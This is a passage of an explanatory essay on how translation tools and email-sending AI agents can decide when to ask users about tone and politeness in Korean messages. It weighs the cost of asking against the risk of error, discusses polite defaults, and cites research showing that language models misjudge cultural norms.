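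The rule also applies to checks that take longer. The question to the sender reduces the chance of an error in the client letter from 10% to 2%. If a bilingual reader would catch 95% of the remaining errors, the expected saving is 0.02 × 300 × 0.95, or 5.7 minutes, which is less than the 20 minutes the review would take the sender. If the whole contract depends on the letter and an error would lose the sender 3,000 minutes, the expected saving is 57 minutes and the review is worthwhile.

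The simple rule assumes that asking never does harm. But a wrong answer can spoil a good draft. If *h* is the chance that the answer turns a right draft into a wrong one, the tool should ask when

*C × (p × f − (1 − p) × h) > c*

Suppose the tool asks the sender to choose between hapsyo and hae, and the sender, who knows neither term, picks at random. Then *f* and *h* are both 50%, and the chance of an error rises from 10% to 50%. Asking "Have you met this client?" is much safer because the sender rarely answers it incorrectly.

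Asking too many questions also does harm, because people stop reading them. Robertson and Díaz recommend concentrating warnings on errors that users can't spot themselves, including changes of tone, and caution that tools may add frustration. They cite an experiment by Miyabe and Yoshino that suggests users struggle to act on numerical quality scores, so a tool shouldn't show the sender a figure like "0.97 bits".

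One remedy is to ask once per recipient instead of once per message. If the sender's answer serves for twenty notes to the same friend, asking takes only 0.025 minutes per note, well below the saving of 0.4 minutes, so the question becomes worthwhile. The tool would have to store personal details, perhaps including the friend's age or rank, and check occasionally whether the relationship has changed.

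### Polite defaults and notes about culture

A tool that never asks how close the sender and recipient are needs a default, and the obvious choice is to be polite. If a message that is too casual does ten times as much harm as one that is too stiff, the tool should write casually only when the two people are more than 91% likely to be close. Most of the sender's friends would then receive formal messages that may sound cold.

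That default would add to an existing bias. Zhao and Hawkins found that models write more distantly where people would show warmth. *XFORMAL* (2021) found a similar bias in older translation programs. When English sentences were translated into another language and back, formal ones mostly stayed formal, while informal ones usually became more formal. Asking the sender one question about their relationship with the recipient would often make a default unnecessary.

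Notes on tone may also teach the sender stereotypes. A note such as "Koreans value hierarchy" could affect how the sender sees every later Korean contact, and it doesn't help much with a particular client.

The models that would write such notes are poor at comparing cultures. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 everyday scenarios were, such as laughing or reading a newspaper in various places. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

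The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey results did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. It was higher for kissing and flirting than for ordinary behaviour such as talking, and a business email probably has more in common with talking. None of the four models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic. A note that people in one country are more easily offended than people in another may therefore name the wrong country.

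When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's ratings were second closest to its US estimates. A tool should therefore at least name the recipient's country in its instructions to the model, although that alone won't make the result accurate.

Senders can also introduce stereotypes. *The Culture Within* (2026) notes that users' claims about a culture may be outdated or wrong, and that models often follow the prompt over what they have learned. If a tool asks "How do Koreans like to receive requests?", a sender who has read that Koreans hate directness may get a draft full of apologies. The tool should instead ask about the particular client, whom the sender knows.

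Notes can follow the same principle by describing the wording rather than what Koreans are like. If a note says "This ending addresses the reader as a close friend", the sender can compare it with their actual relationship to the reader or look up the ending in a grammar.

### Agents that send messages themselves

All these flags work only if the sender sees the draft. An AI agent that can send email from the user's account may skip that step. If it writes to the client in Seoul on its own initiative, nobody will see a note beside the Korean text before the email goes out. Instead of only adding a note when the tone is uncertain, the agent must stop and ask the user before sending.

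The rule for questions also applies to agents, but the numbers differ. Suppose a message has a 2% chance of containing an error that would waste 30 minutes, and asking would fix the error 80% of the time. Asking would save an expected 0.48 minutes, just under the half minute that it takes, so the agent should send the message. If the agent is about to send the same text to fifty clients, and the error would affect all of them, the expected saving is 24 minutes. The agent should then stop and ask once, before sending the first message.

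An agent's makers could turn this into a few fixed conditions. The agent would ask its user before sending a first message to anyone in a language the user can't read, before sending a refusal, complaint or unusual request, and before sending any message whose speech level differs from that of the user's earlier messages to the same person. It could send a routine confirmation in an established exchange without asking. Fixed conditions seem safer than leaving the decision to the model, because Jeong and colleagues found that car assistants scored lower on asking for clarification than on staying consistent over a conversation, although some of those situations were ambiguous enough for human judges to differ.

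An agent with access to the user's mailbox has evidence that a translation program lacks. Earlier messages may show how long the two people have known each other and which speech level they use. But the agent should not simply copy the client's level, because a senior client may write in hae and still expect a polite reply.

When the agent does stop, it should ask the user about things the user knows: "This is your first message to Ms Kim, and it turns down her proposal. Have you met her, and do you want her to feel free to make another proposal?" An "Approve" button under a Korean email achieves little, since the user can't judge the text and will probably press it. If the user doesn't reply, the agent should hold the message. If a deadline makes that impossible and the user has agreed in advance, it could send the message in plain English with a line explaining that the user doesn't speak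 Korean.
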